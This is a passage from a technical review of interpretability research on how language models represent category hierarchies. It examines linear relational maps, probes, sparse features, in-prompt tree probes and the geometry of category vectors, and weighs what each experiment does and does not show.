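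One possible explanation is that a foreign map finds the right feature, but imprecisely. Suppose the hidden states of Asian countries are (1, 0) and those of African countries are (−1, 0), and a foreign map gives the concept vectors (0.3, 0.95) for Asia and (−0.3, −0.95) for Africa. The readout is still perfect, because an Asian country has a dot product of 0.3 with the first vector and −0.3 with the second, and the reverse holds for an African country. But an edit from Africa to Asia should move the state by (2, 0), and these vectors move it by (0.6, 1.9). Most of that movement is in an irrelevant direction, and the African country ends up at (−0.4, 1.9), still on the African side. The edit fails even though both domains use the same feature.

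Alternatively, the readout may depend mostly on the vector for the parent's name, in which case many different maps would work. The high accuracy across domains would then be weak evidence of a shared code for hierarchy.

The text around the name may also affect the map. The map for occupations comes from prompts with five solved examples about people, and the map for countries from prompts about places. Shafran and Geva found that a model's sensitive directions depend on the text, so two prompts could produce different maps even if the model stored both hierarchies in the same way. Low overlap alone therefore doesn't show that the stored categories occupy different subspaces. Comparing maps from the same domain and depth but with different examples would help show how much the overlap depends on the prompt.

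A similar pattern appeared when Sadeghi and Becker moved directions from one model to another using linear maps fitted on neutral text. The probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance. When used as an edit, the mean difference kept less of its effect in 11 of 12 model pairs, although nine of the pairs were inconclusive by the researchers' own criteria. An inexact map may simply harm editing more than reading.

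Shafran and Geva's method could help separate some of these explanations. They trained probes restricted to directions that the model's output is sensitive to. This improved the median effect of edits by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and reduced the probes' accuracy by only 3%. A similar experiment with LHE could take the concept vectors from a foreign map and remove everything outside the home domain's subspace. If the edits then worked, it would mean the foreign map had found the right feature along with a lot of noise. If they still failed, the case for separate features would be stronger.

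The domains also differ in relation type, since only locations form a part-of hierarchy. A failed transfer between locations and persons could therefore come from the change of relation, the change of subject, or both. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) sorts 19 relations into four families, with taxonomy and part–whole kept apart, and compares transfer within and between families. This design could help distinguish these causes.

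### Editing sparse features

Diera and Scherp looked for units smaller than a whole direction, using sparse autoencoders. These networks are trained to express a hidden state as a sum of a few feature vectors from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each feature will have a single recognisable meaning.

Diera and Scherp started from their linear probes for four relations between words: is-a, its reverse, synonymy and antonymy. For each relation, they picked the features with the largest weights in the probe, 256 for Llama 3.1 8B and 296 for Pythia-70M and GPT-2, which is less than 1% of the dictionary. They added these features to sentences with unrelated words and measured how many more of the sentences the probe assigned to the relation. They also removed the features from sentences with related words and measured how many the probe no longer assigned to it.

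| Model | Relation | Gained by adding features | Lost by removing features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | is-a | 25% | 14% |
| Pythia-70M | reverse | 16% | 20% |
| GPT-2 | is-a | 9% | 4% |
| GPT-2 | reverse | 4% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | is-a | 69% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | reverse | 75% | 41% |

Only Llama 3.1 8B showed large effects. Random features had less than a tenth of the effect of the selected ones. The gain from adding features, averaged over the four relations, fell from 72% to 48% in sentences of the form "A occurs with B", which the probe had not seen in training.

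Diera and Scherp conclude that Llama encodes is-a redundantly, across many features, and its reverse in a more compact set that is easier to disrupt. The percentages for Llama support this only weakly, since 35% and 41% are close. The probe's margin, which is the correct relation's score minus the highest score among the other relations, is better evidence. Removing features lowered the margin by 0.18 standardised units for is-a and by 0.94 for the reverse.

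They see the same asymmetry when they swap the two words and the expected label. In Llama, accuracy fell from 88% to 81% on the is-a pairs and from 89% to 65% on the reverse pairs. But swapping a reverse pair turns it into an is-a pair, so the 65% and the original 88% are scores for the same relation, in the same word order, on different word pairs. The probe must therefore have learned something about the particular words in each set, and the asymmetry may partly reflect how the researchers drew the pairs from WordNet.

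None of these edits test whether the model uses the features. They measure only the probe's label, and removing the features with the most weight in a linear probe is bound to affect that label. Diera and Scherp acknowledge this and make no claim about the model's predictions. The edits of Sakata and colleagues are better evidence of use, despite the loose criterion, because they change what the model predicts.

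### Trees that exist only in the prompt

*H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies hierarchies that a model can't have learned in training. Each prompt shows a small binary tree whose nodes are labelled with random numbers, and the model has to give the shortest path from one node to another. The main trees have three or seven nodes. The best model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained to reason step by step, got 88.5% of the paths exactly right.

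The researchers took the hidden states at the node labels in the model's answer and reduced them to the ten directions with the most variation. They then fitted two linear probes, one to find a subspace in which the distance between two nodes matches the number of links between them, and one to find a direction that tracks a node's depth. On larger trees with up to four levels below the root, the distance probe still did well, but the depth probe's predictions correlated only 0.2 to 0.3 with the true depths.

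Dawes and colleagues tested whether the model uses this subspace by removing its six dimensions, five for distance and one for depth. If P is the matrix that projects a hidden state x onto the subspace, the edited state is x − Px. This lowered accuracy about as much as removing the six directions in which hidden states varied most during the model's reasoning. The model evidently depends on something in the subspace, but this comparison doesn't show that it depends on the tree structure in particular, because removing any six important directions might do similar damage.

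The evidence from school mathematics problems is weaker. Another language model judged which steps in a written solution depended on which earlier ones, and the researchers fitted the distance probe to the resulting graph. On problems the reasoning model had solved, removing the probe's subspace lowered accuracy by 5.49 percentage points (about 20 problems), compared with 2.75 points (about 10 problems) for a random subspace of the same size. A chat model of the same size lost 33.77 points, compared with 6.23 for the random subspace. Dawes and colleagues attribute the chat model's larger losses to a more fragile computation, not a stronger representation of hierarchy.

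In a third task, the reasoning model had to name the common ancestor of two nodes. It originally answered 33 of 82 questions correctly. After the researchers removed the subspace, it still got 17 of these right, compared with 24 after they removed a random subspace. But it also got 16 questions right that it had previously got wrong, so its total score stayed at 33. Removing the subspace therefore seems more likely to have disturbed uncertain answers than to have taken out a component the model needed.

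These trees resemble is-a hierarchies only in their arrangement of parents and children. Node 5 is neither a kind of node 0 nor a part of it, and it inherits no properties from it. The model reads the links from the prompt and needs them only for the current task, whereas it has to learn in training that dolphins are mammals. The experiments are therefore evidence that a model can build a temporary representation of a tree, but not that it stores its knowledge of animals or places in the same form. Random labels do have one advantage over real categories, which is that the probes can't be picking up an association from the training data. Osaka and Japan occur together in many texts, but nothing outside the prompt connects node 5 to node 0.

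## How is-a compares with other relations

Sakata and colleagues tested only hierarchies, so their scores can't show whether a model encodes "a dolphin is a mammal" more linearly than "the plural of dog is dogs" or "the capital of Peru is Lima". Hernandez and colleagues used LREs to test several kinds of relation in GPT-J, and found that the map from objects to their categories was more faithful than average, while the map from cities to countries was less faithful than average. Later studies suggest that such differences depend less on the type of relation than on how many answers it has, how its pairs overlap, and how readily the model produces the answer given the subject.

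### Word forms and word meanings

The widest comparisons use the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which contains 40 relations between words. Ten are inflections ("dog" and "dogs"), and ten are derivations ("fulfill" and "fulfillment"). Ten are lexicographic, such as is-a, part-of, synonymy and antonymy. The last ten are encyclopedic, such as the relation between countries and their languages.

*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* reports LREs for most of these relations in GPT-J. They were faithful 95% of the time on 14 relations between word forms and 61% on relations of meaning and fact. When the researchers dropped the constant b and kept only the matrix W, the gap widened, with 90% on word forms and 40% on the rest.

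Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Decoding of Morphology Relations in Language Models*, suggest that the matrix W changes a word's form while the constant shifts the output to another concept. On the relation between things and their colours in Llama-7b, W alone was faithful 19% of the time, adding only the constant to the subject's state scored 45%, and the full LRE scored 70%. The constant is the same for every subject, so it can move the output towards colour words in general but not towards the right colour for a particular fruit. Is-a resembles the colour relation in that many subjects share a few answers, so the constant may matter a lot there too. The scores for is-a appear only in a chart.

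Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, used a definition that treats the two words symmetrically. If e₁ and e₂ are the words' vectors, a relation is linear if there are two matrices L and R such that

Le₁ + Re₂ = 0

for related pairs and for no others. Many relations don't meet this condition exactly, so the researchers minimised the average of ‖Le₁ + Re₂‖² over the related pairs while keeping it at 1 or more for every unrelated pair. The minimum is the relation's error. Zero means a perfect fit, and an error of 1 means that related pairs are on average no closer to zero than unrelated pairs are allowed to be.

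They extended each BATS relation to 100 entries and tested two BERT-type models and GloVe, a set of static word vectors.

| Relations | GloVe | RoBERTa | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Derivation, average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encyclopedic, average | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Lexicographic, average | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Part and whole | 1.30 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| Antonyms with no middle ground | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

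The last two rows are single relations from the lexicographic group. Is-a is in the same group, but the paper gives no separate score for it. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues conclude that word-form relations are almost perfectly linear and that errors grow when a word can be paired with several others.

### How overlapping pairs force errors

Those results are weaker evidence about the models than they seem, because the list of pairs can produce both the zeros and the errors regardless of the vectors.

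A GloVe vector has 300 numbers, so a pair of words has 600. Each derivational relation in the study has at most 202 related pairs, which together span at most 202 dimensions. L and R can therefore be chosen to depend only on dimensions outside that span, so that every related pair gives exactly zero and an unrelated pair normally doesn't. Random vectors would usually pass this test too. The researchers held out no pairs, so the zeros don't show that the fitted matrices would work on new words.

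The errors have a similar explanation. Suppose the list of is-a pairs contains "dolphin, animal", "sparrow, animal" and "sparrow, bird". With each pair written as one long vector,

(dolphin, bird) = (dolphin, animal) − (sparrow, animal) + (sparrow, bird).

If L and R give zero for the three true pairs, they must also give zero for "a dolphin is a bird", whatever the vectors are. The same thing happens with languages. If the matrices pair Australia with English, India with English and India with Hindi, they must also pair Australia with Hindi.

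A list that gives each word parents at several levels therefore can't be exactly linear under this definition, however well the model represents the hierarchy. The conflict disappears if each child has only one parent, as in the data of Sakata and colleagues, because if "dolphin" and "sparrow" share a parent, neither has another parent that could differ. So the large lexicographic errors aren't evidence that models encode is-a badly. They show why a single linear equation for "is any kind of" is a stricter requirement than a separate map for each step.

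### Predicting an LRE without the relation

Rohweder and colleagues asked why LREs work well for some relations and badly for others. In OLMo-3-7B, the LRE for a country's capital was faithful 87.5% of the time, while the one for a person's father was faithful 7.5% of the time. The researchers proposed that success depends on what the model has encoded about the subject before it processes the question, rather than on how linear the relation is.

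To test this, they put names into the neutral prompt "{} is known for" and computed the derivatives of the output with respect to the name's hidden state. They call the result an entity lens. For an entity with state s, it is

average of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ),

where the sᵢ are the states of other entities of the same type and the Jᵢ are the Jacobians at those states. Subtracting sᵢ brings out what distinguishes, say, Cairo from other cities. The researchers passed this vector through the model's final scoring step, which ranks every token in the vocabulary. They then looked up the rank of the answer that the model gives when someone does ask about the relation. If "Egypt" ranks near the top for Cairo, the lens has found the country although no prompt mentioned countries.

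For each relation, they took the median rank over all subjects. Relations with better median ranks tended to have more faithful LREs (rank correlation 0.74 across 28 relations). The table shows the four relations that link a child to a parent, and three others for comparison.

| Relation | Subjects per answer | Median rank of the answer in the lens | LRE faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| City to country | 1.3 | 3 | 0.89 |
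| Landmark to country | 9 | 49 | 0.80 |
| Landmark to continent | 189 | 270 | 0.92 |
| Person to occupation | 27 | 550 | 0.71 |
| Country to capital | 1 | 7 | 0.88 |
| Person to father | 1 | 5,100 | 0.07 |
| Company to chief executive | 1 | 32,000 | 0.05 |

By this measure, hierarchical relations are typical or somewhat better. The three part-of relations are in the upper half of the 28 relations, and occupation is in the middle. Non-hierarchical relations can also score high. The LREs for athletes' sports and people's native languages were faithful more than 90% of the time.

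The researchers also checked whether the lens reflects what the model tends to write. They had the model continue two neutral openings for each subject, such as "{} is best known for", and counted how often a distinctive word from the correct answer appeared. The country appeared for 96% of cities and 56% of landmarks, the occupation for 25% of people, and the father for 11%. Across 14 relations, this measure of prominence correlated at 0.57 with how often the lens put the correct answer in its top five.

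The lens is much worse at predicting which individual facts an LRE will get right. Within a relation, the median correlation was only 0.24, and for occupations it was −0.39. One reason is that the model's hidden state may represent a different entity with the same surname. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens returned words that fit Henry Sobel, a Brazilian rabbi. For Rolf Thommessen, also listed as an actor, the top result was a fragment of "whistleblower", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for whistleblowing work. An LRE is unlikely to map such a state to "actor", but that failure is unrelated to how the model encodes is-a.

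The correlation across relations also varies with the model and the prompt. In six other models it ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. For Qwen3 8B it was 0.34 with the original prompt and 0.66 after the researchers added a blank line before the name, which removed some abnormally large hidden states. In that model, decoding the subject's hidden state directly, without any derivatives, predicted faithfulness even better, with a correlation of 0.79. This fits the idea that the subject's state matters, but it doesn't show that the entity lens is the best way to read it.

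More important for is-a, the study has no relations between common nouns. Rohweder and colleagues included only relations whose subjects are named entities, because their prompt, as in "Cairo is known for", doesn't suit verbs, adjectives or abstractions such as occupations. The study's only clear is-a relation links people to their occupations. Whether "mammal" is prominent in the state for "dolphin", and whether that predicts anything, remains untested.

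### Continents and other short lists

The LRE for continents is more faithful than the LRE for countries, even though the right continent has a median rank of only about 270, well behind the right country. The continent LRE's score is 24 percentage points higher than the lens predicts. Rohweder and colleagues attribute this to the small number of continents. The relation between first names and genders is similar, since no name is famous for its gender but there are only two possible answers.

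The continent data are also badly unbalanced, with Antarctica the answer for 74% of the landmarks. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) excluded this relation from *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* for that reason. If the model's own answers have a similar mix, a map that always gave Antarctica would match about 74% of them, only about 18 points below the LRE's 92%.

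At the other extreme, almost every person has a different father, and the LRE's faithfulness is 38 points lower than the lens predicts. Across the 28 relations, actual faithfulness minus predicted faithfulness rises with the number of subjects per answer, with a correlation of 0.60. The number of subjects per answer predicts faithfulness poorly by itself, with a correlation of 0.36. But when the researchers controlled for it, the correlation between the lens and faithfulness rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.76, so the two factors seem to influence faithfulness separately.

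Ease and prominence can work against each other in a hierarchy, because answers near the top of the tree are easier but may be less prominent. For a landmark, the continent is the easier answer, but the country is more prominent. A high score near the top of a tree is therefore poor evidence that the model encodes broad categories more clearly than narrow ones.

### When the method misses linear structure

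A low LRE score can also come from the method. The researchers behind *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* trained a linear probe that needs no derivatives. For each possible answer y, the probe has a weight vector and a constant, which turn the hidden state for a text into a probability q(y). The model, when asked the question directly, gives the answer a probability p(y). Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

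Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)],

which is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. The probe is therefore learning the model's answers, right or wrong, and it has to match the model's confidence as well as its first choice.

The paper covers four relations between a sentence and one of its properties: language, tense, whether it expresses an opinion, and whether it is true. None is a hierarchical is-a relation, but the results show how much linearity can depend on the model. On sentences left out of training, the probe's agreement with Llama 3.1 8B about the language had an F-score of 0.98, compared with 0.62 for Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model from Google. Scores for tense and truth were high in both models.

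The paper also guards against trivial success. If a model gives nearly the same probabilities for every sentence, a probe can match them using only its constants, without using the hidden state. The researchers therefore compute a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the model's answers vary less. Gemma 2 scored 0.91 when asked whether sentences were opinions, so its results on that question are little evidence for or against linear encoding. A similar check would have revealed the problem with Antarctica.

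Probe results also depend on the layer and the wording of the prompt. In Llama, the probe could detect language and tense from the early layers, while its scores for opinion and truth peaked in the middle layers. Changing the answers for truth from "True" and "False" to "Yes" and "No" or "Valid" and "Invalid" had little effect in Llama but a large one in Gemma, especially in the early layers. Asking about the language in Italian instead of English lowered the probe's score in Llama by about 7 points. Testing is-a with one prompt at one layer may therefore miss structure that another prompt or layer would reveal.

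When the researchers ran LREs on the same four relations, only the results for truth came close to the probe's. So an LRE can fail even when a linear readout exists. This is a reason for caution about calling "father of" nonlinear, but the probe couldn't settle that case because it learns a separate weight vector for every answer, and nearly every father in the data is the answer for only one person. For is-a, the probe could recognise new children of known parents but not new parents, which is the same limit Chanin and colleagues faced.

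Some relations may leave a pattern that no single direction captures. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) compared words for states of water with Celsius temperatures in Gemma 2 2B. The step from "icy water" to "boiling water" was nearly perpendicular to the step from 1 °C to 100 °C, and matching steps had an average cosine of 0.07. But steps that were similar among the water words tended to have counterparts that were similar among the temperatures. The correlation between the two patterns was 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 with shuffled labels. Similarly, a model could arrange breeds under "dog" much as it arranges species under "bird" without using the same direction for both, and a search for a single is-a direction would miss the shared arrangement.

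### How often the two names occur together

Merullo and colleagues looked in the training text for the cause of linear encoding. For 24 factual relations, they counted how often each subject and its object occurred in the same stretch of text while OLMo was training. They also computed an LRE and a causality score for each relation. A relation's average count correlated with its causality score at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for counts of the subject alone and 0.59 for counts of the object alone.

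Models seem to encode a relation linearly once its subjects and objects occur together often enough in the training text. In OLMo-7B, relations nearly always had a causality score above 0.9 once their subjects and objects had occurred together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. Whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in OLMo's training made no difference, so relations with common pairs had good LREs even in a model that had seen only 2% of its training text.

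A model can learn rare facts without encoding them linearly. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given five examples, but only 44% of the edits worked. The stars and their constellations had occurred together only about 21 times on average in the training data. This was one of only two relations in the study where accuracy far exceeded causality (the share of edits that worked).

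Merullo and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes linear encoding, because proving that would require training new models on altered text. Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker link in OLMo-3-7B, where the number of documents containing both names had a correlation of 0.46 with faithfulness. The frequency of the object alone was a better predictor, at 0.57, and the entity lens was better than either. The two studies aren't directly comparable because they use different models, and one measures whether edits succeed while the other measures whether predictions agree.

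Frequency is harder to apply to links such as dolphin to mammal. For eight commonsense relations, its correlation with causality was only 0.42. Merullo and colleagues note that counting how often two terms appear together may miss some passages from which a model learns the link between them. For example, a passage can define what a historian is without containing both "researching history" and "historian". Similarly, a model may learn something about mammals from a text about dolphins nursing their young, even if the word "mammal" doesn't appear.

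### Why LHE works better in some domains

These results suggest two explanations for the differences between LHE's five domains. Domains with fewer candidate parents may be easier, or LHE may work best where the parent is prominent in the child's hidden state. No published experiment tests either explanation on LHE, so what follows is inferred from the averages.

In all four models, LHE is most accurate for organisations, followed by persons, organisms, locations and research topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the lowest step in each tree has 18 types of organisation, 33 occupations, 48 groups of organisms, 168 countries and 140 research fields to choose from. Accuracy therefore falls as the number of candidates rises, except that LHE is more accurate for locations than for research topics, which have fewer candidates. Counting the categories that the filter removed doesn't change this pattern.

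A long list of candidates probably lowers the score because it contains more close alternatives to the right answer. A city in Laos has to match "Laos" better than "Thailand" and "Cambodia", whereas the closest wrong answers for a car maker, among 18 types of organisation, may be quite different from it. Lucky guesses don't explain the difference. If every parent at a level is a candidate, random guessing would score between 8% and 11% in each domain, because the levels near the top have few candidates everywhere.

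However, the number of candidates can't explain the scores for research topics, which have fewer candidates than locations but score 9 to 23 points lower, depending on the model. Prominence may help explain this gap. After the name "Information Retrieval and Search Behavior", a model seems more likely to write about search engines than about the physical sciences, its category in the catalogue. Lucky guesses in the filter may also account for some of the gap.

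But prominence predicts the wrong result for the one pair of domains with measurements. In OLMo-3-7B, countries are far more prominent for cities than occupations are for people, so LHE should do better on locations than on persons. It does worse in all four models. This could be because the two studies used different items. Rohweder and colleagues measured prominence on 24 cities and on hundreds of people, some of them obscure. Sakata and colleagues used about 25,000 places, including little-known ones such as Leping and Silvassa, and about 200 people proposed by GPT-5, such as Lionel Messi. "Soccer player" is probably more prominent for Messi than "China" is for Leping.

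The number of candidates is therefore the better-supported explanation, although five domains is a small sample and they differ in many other ways. A direct test would give every child the same number of candidates, such as its true parent and 14 others from the same level, and record how often the model names the parent without being asked. If the model then did as well on locations as on organisations, the number of candidates would explain most of the gap. If it still did better on children with prominent parents within each domain, prominence would have a separate effect.

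## Angles and distances between concepts

A readout can succeed at every level of a tree even if the vectors have no tree-like arrangement, as in the flat layout of Egypt, Kenya, Japan and India. Measuring angles and distances between category vectors tests the arrangement more directly. Park and colleagues worked out which angles a hierarchy should produce among a model's unembedding vectors, then measured them for more than 900 WordNet categories.

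### Why raw angles mean little

Angles between unembedding vectors depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Suppose two tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. Doubling the first number in every unembedding vector and halving the first number in every last hidden state leaves all the dot products, and so the model's predictions, unchanged. But the two vectors are now (2, 0) and (2, 1), which are about 27 degrees apart.

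*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposed using the coordinates in which independent concepts are perpendicular. Two concepts are independent if any value of one can occur with any value of the other. For example, a word's gender is independent of its language, since both French and English have words for men and for women. The dot product in these coordinates is called the causal inner product.

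Researchers can estimate the coordinates by whitening the unembedding vectors:

g(y) = Σ^(−1/2) (γ(y) − μ),

where μ is the average unembedding vector over the vocabulary and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the vectors spread around μ. After whitening, the spread is the same in every direction. Perpendicular directions then have a concrete meaning, because the dot product of two directions equals the covariance of the words' scores along them. If "animal" is perpendicular to "bird rather than fish", a word's score on one is uncorrelated with its score on the other across the whole vocabulary.

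### One vector per category

In Park and colleagues' theory, adding the vector for "animal" to the last hidden state must make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of "robin" and "trout". If those odds changed, the vector would be a mixture of "animal" and something more specific.

The second requirement determines how the vector relates to each word. Adding a vector ℓ changes the log-odds between two words by ℓ · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)). For this to be zero for every pair of animals, all animal words must have the same dot product with ℓ. All other words must also share one value, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. Park and colleagues then choose the length of ℓ so that

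ℓ · g(y) = ‖ℓ‖² if y belongs to the category, and 0 if it doesn't.

Training is unlikely to produce this pattern exactly, so they expect the values to scatter around ‖ℓ‖² and 0. They estimate the direction of ℓ as

C†m,

where m is the average of the category's whitened word vectors and C† is a pseudo-inverse of their covariance matrix. This direction keeps the category's words close to each other and far from zero. The formula is similar to the one Sadeghi and Becker used to generate their range of directions for probing and editing.

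### Why the refinement should be perpendicular to the parent

If exact vectors exist for all the categories involved, Park and colleagues' theorem makes four predictions:

- The vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "bird".
- It is also perpendicular to the step from "bird" to "fish".
- The step from "plant" to "animal" is perpendicular to the step from "bird" to "fish".
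- The step from "organism" to "animal" is perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "bird".

The second prediction starts from the words in a category. The "animal" vector has the same dot product with "robin" and "trout", so it is perpendicular to the difference between the two word vectors. Extending this result from words to categories requires assuming the causal inner product, under which the vector that steers from "bird" to "fish" is aligned with the differences between bird words and fish words. Without this assumption, the vector that changes a prediction could point in a different direction from the one that separates the words.

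A two-dimensional example satisfies all the conditions exactly:

| Category or word | Vector |
|---|---|
| animal | (2, 0) |
| bird | (2, 2) |
| fish | (2, −2) |
| "robin" | (2, 2) |
| "trout" | (2, −2) |
| "stone" | (0, 0) |

The difference between the "bird" and "animal" vectors is (0, 2), which is perpendicular to the "animal" vector, (2, 0). "Robin" and "trout" each have a dot product of 4 with the "animal" vector, which equals that vector's squared length, and "stone" has a dot product of 0 with it.

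If the last hidden state is (1, 1), "robin", "trout" and "stone" score 4, 0 and 0, and the model gives "robin" a probability of about 96%. Adding half the "animal" vector changes the state to (2, 1) and the scores to 6, 2 and 0. This makes "stone" less likely but leaves the odds between "robin" and "trout" unchanged, because their scores still differ by 4.

In the example, steering from "bird" to "fish" leaves "animal" only roughly unchanged, although people often reverse the argument and say that it should stay the same. Adding half of the step from "bird" to "fish" moves the state from (1, 1) to (1, −1). The total probability of the two animals is 98.2% at both points but falls to 93.7% halfway between them, at (1, 0). The edit does not change the state's dot product with the "animal" vector, but the probability of an animal also depends on how the score is divided between the two animals.

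### Tests on Gemma and Llama 3

The main tests used Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and represents each as a vector with 2,048 dimensions. For each category, Park and colleagues fitted a vector to 70% of the words and tested it on the other 30%. They divided each word's dot product with the category vector by that vector's squared length, so the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. The training words average exactly 1 by construction, but the test words also averaged close to 1, and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words, the average for the test words fell to about 0. The vectors of a category's words therefore share a component that also appears in members left out of the fitting.

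They also calculated the effect of adding the difference between two parents' vectors to the last hidden state. The table gives the average change in log-odds, with standard deviations, between words of the two parents and between words of two categories below one of those parents.

| Vector added | Change between the parents | Categories below | Change between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.1 ± 1.2 | mammal and reptile | −0.1 ± 1.2 |
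| fluid to solid | 9.8 ± 1.1 | crystal and food | 0.4 ± 1.5 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.4 ± 0.9 | athlete and player | −0.2 ± 1.1 |

The side effects average close to zero but are not small for individual pairs. A change of 1.2 in log-odds multiplies or divides the odds by more than three, so moving from "plant" to "animal" can noticeably favour one mammal over one reptile. The calculation uses only the unembedding vectors, because the change doesn't depend on the text. It is therefore a weaker test of what the model uses than the edits of Sakata and colleagues, which passed through later layers. The category vectors in this table came from all the available words, including those used to measure the effect.

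To test the main prediction, Park and colleagues computed the cosine between each parent's vector and the step from parent to child, which is 0 when the two are perpendicular. The values were close to 0 for nouns and verbs in Gemma and for nouns in Llama 3 8B. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* repeated the noun test on Gemma and also found cosines close to 0. When Park and colleagues centred the vectors without whitening them, the pattern disappeared.

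### Would any grouping pass?

*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* calls these results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces" and reports similar results from random data. An earlier post by the same critics, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, made the same objection using emotions and meaningless groupings.

High dimension makes near-perpendicular vectors common. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in size, which is 0.02 for Gemma. Whitening strengthens the effect by removing directions that many vectors share. Suppose random vectors have 100 dimensions and spread ten times as far along one of them as along the others. Their cosines are typically about 0.35 in size, but only 0.1 after whitening. With few vectors, whitening can erase the original arrangement. For example, it turns any triangle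 in a plane into an equilateral one. Gemma has over 100 times as many tokens as dimensions, so whitening preserves far more of the original arrangement.

The critics also object to the polytopes, the flat-sided shapes, such as triangles and pyramids, that Park and colleagues use to represent sets of categories. Each corner of a polytope is the vector for one category. Three categories should form a triangle, because if their vectors lay on a line, the model couldn't raise the probability of one without changing the odds between the other two. But any three vectors form a triangle unless they lie on a line, so finding a triangle is no evidence that the categories belong together.

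Park replied on LessWrong, where the critics had posted their work. He agreed that the first version of the paper lacked sufficient baselines and described the ones his team had added. He also disputed a plot meant to show "sadness" as perpendicular to the step between "joy" and "sadness", because the critics had not estimated a vector for "joy". When he estimated one from their word lists, the cosine was 0.68. He said the theory also predicts that the words in each category concentrate at that category's corner of the polytope. In practice they are somewhat scattered.

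### What each control rules out

One added control replaces each parent with a random category, which moves the cosines far from 0 and answers the simplest form of the objection. If a child and a supposed parent have perpendicular vectors of equal length, the cosine between the parent vector and the vector from parent to child is −0.71. The cosine is 0 only if the child's dot product with the parent equals the parent's squared length, which isn't the case for unrelated vectors.

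A child category's refinement (its vector minus its parent's) can be perpendicular to the parent's vector simply because the two categories share words. Suppose a parent's 100 words have random, mutually perpendicular vectors of squared length 2,048, and 50 of those words make up the child. If each category's vector is the average of its words' vectors, the parent's squared length is 2,048/100, and so is its dot product with the child. The refinement is therefore exactly perpendicular to the parent, even though the word vectors encode no meaning. Park and colleagues found the same thing when they shuffled the word vectors but kept the category lists.

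They therefore repeated the test with 70% of each category's words, drawn independently for parent and child, so the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's words. In the random example, this lowers the cosine to about −0.24. The cosines for the shuffled vectors in Gemma also fell to around −0.2, while those for the real vectors stayed close to 0. So shared words alone don't explain the result for real categories.

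However, an invented parent can still pass. Suppose the vectors for birds, metals and occupations are (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). A meaningless parent that combines them has the average vector (1, 1, 1). The refinement from this parent to birds is (2, −1, −1), which is perpendicular to (1, 1, 1), and the refinements to metals and occupations are perpendicular to it too. Computing the averages from only 70% of the words would barely change them if the words in each category are similar. New birds would also score correctly on the invented parent. This is a version of the critics' argument about "bleggs" and "rubes" that uses real categories instead of letters. None of Park and colleagues' controls tests for it.

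The average cosine between a parent's vector and its refinements is uninformative for a related reason. If the parent's vector is the average of its children's vectors, the refinements (each child's vector minus the parent's) add up to zero, and so do their dot products with the parent's vector. Only the spread of the individual cosines shows whether each refinement is perpendicular to the parent's vector.

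Park and colleagues also report better evidence of a hierarchy. In Gemma, sibling categories such as mammals and birds have similar vectors, and the similarity disappears when the researchers shuffle the word vectors. In the invented example, the vectors for birds and metals have a cosine of 0. Unlike perpendicular refinements, similarity between siblings can therefore distinguish a real parent category from an arbitrary one.

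A stricter test would leave out a whole branch of the hierarchy when fitting the parent's vector. For example, a vector for "animal" fitted only to birds and mammals should still classify fish as animals. An invented parent of birds, metals and occupations would fail this test, because fitting its vector to birds and metals gives (1.5, 1.5, 0), which has a dot product of 0 with the vector for occupations.

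### Single tokens at the last layer

Sakata and colleagues point out that because the method relies on unembedding vectors, it can't handle a link such as "Babe Ruth" to "baseball player". *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* adds that the formalism in the earlier work on paired words doesn't obviously cover abstract concepts such as truthfulness.

Whitening is also justified only at the output, where the model compares hidden states with a fixed set of word vectors. Park and colleagues call the geometry of the internal layers an important open question. One difficulty is that hidden states vary with the text. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) measured how the hidden states of about 1,000 words moved when a neutral prompt changed to one about, for example, the word's category or sensory properties. Words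 moved in different directions, and the most common direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation. An angle between two categories in a middle layer may therefore depend on the prompt.

### How a tree fits in flat space

Distances offer a way to test a whole tree at once. A simple construction shows that they can match it exactly. Give every link its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and represent each item by the sum of the links between it and the top:

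| Item | Vector |
|---|---|
| animal | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| bird | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| fish | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| robin | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| trout | (0, 1, 0, 1) |

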